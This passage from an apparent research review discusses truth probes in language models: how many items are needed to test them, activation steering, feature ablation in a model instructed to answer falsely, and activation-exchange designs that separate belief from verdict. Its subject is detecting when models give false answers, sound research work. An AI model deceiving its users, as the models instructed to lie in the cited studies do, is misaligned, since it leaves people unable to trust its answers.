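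Answers are also the only way to close the gap that von Klinski and colleagues left between truth and default belief. Researchers could leave the assistant's consistent errors out of the training set, such as the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and check whether the probe scores them as true. They would need plenty of them, and errors are rare on easy material. Jayabahu gives a simple rule for comparisons of this kind. If two labels agree on a share p of the items and the test needs at least m disagreements, it needs

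N ≥ m / (1 − p)

items in all. With m at 25, that means 500 items for a model that is right 95% of the time and 2,500 for one that is right 99% of the time. The city set used by Poulis and colleagues has 1,594 statements, so a model with 99% accuracy would get only about 16 wrong.

### Changing the activations

Correlations between scores and answers still can't show that the model uses what the probe reads. Adarsh and colleagues pushed activations along truth directions, which almost always switched the model's label between "True" and "False" in three of their four models, with or without a supporting passage. But their prompts asked for a label, so the push may have acted on the answer. Ying and colleagues found that directions specific to one kind of truth changed the behaviour of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model more than a general direction did. So a direction that works across many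 datasets may not be the one that has the most effect on the model's behaviour.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined this mismatch more closely in Gemma 2 9B, under an instruction to answer falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by their alignment with a truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. The top 16 features on the two lists had only 2 in common. They then removed groups of 16 features. Removing features from both lists changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features.

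The evidence does not establish that the shared features carry the model's belief. The researchers chose them partly for their effect on the answer, so a larger effect is not surprising. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", regardless of whether the statements were true. Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as control over the output, not a return to honesty. Features that favour the word "True" could also explain this pattern.

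An exchange between statements avoids this ambiguity. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) used one to study how a model represents people's birth years. It transplanted the part of the activation that lies along a probe's direction from one person to another, and tested whether the model's predicted decade moved towards that of the source. For truth, let x be the activation for a false statement, y the activation for a true one, and v the probe's direction with length 1. The altered activation is

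x′ = x + [(y − x) · v] v

If the model uses this direction for truth, it should now respond to the false statement as if it were true. The reverse exchange should make it respond to a true statement as if it were false, and an exchange between two true statements should have little effect. A general bias towards "yes" can't produce that pattern.

Exchanging truth components can distinguish a belief from a verdict only if we measure the effect on something other than a verdict. Suppose the model reads "The city of Paris is in Egypt" after the meaningless opening and is then asked which currency a visitor to Paris should carry. If replacing the statement's truth component with that of a true statement makes "Egyptian pounds" more likely, the model is relying on that component although nobody asked it to judge anything. If the exchange changes answers only when the model is asked whether the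 statement is true, the probe has probably found a verdict.

### How much of this exists

A literature search in December 2026 found no study that had run the whole design. Poulis and colleagues come closest to the central comparison. They used identical statements, matched openings, every layer, and both frozen and refitted probes, but they did not include an irrelevant judgement or analyse the models' answers. Von Klinski and colleagues recorded answers and used shared contexts, but they varied the role and never removed the question. Jayabahu used random codes on facts that the prompt itself supplied. Since Poulis and colleagues have released their code and statements, someone could run the central comparison by adding a language question, translating half the statements and recording the models' answers.
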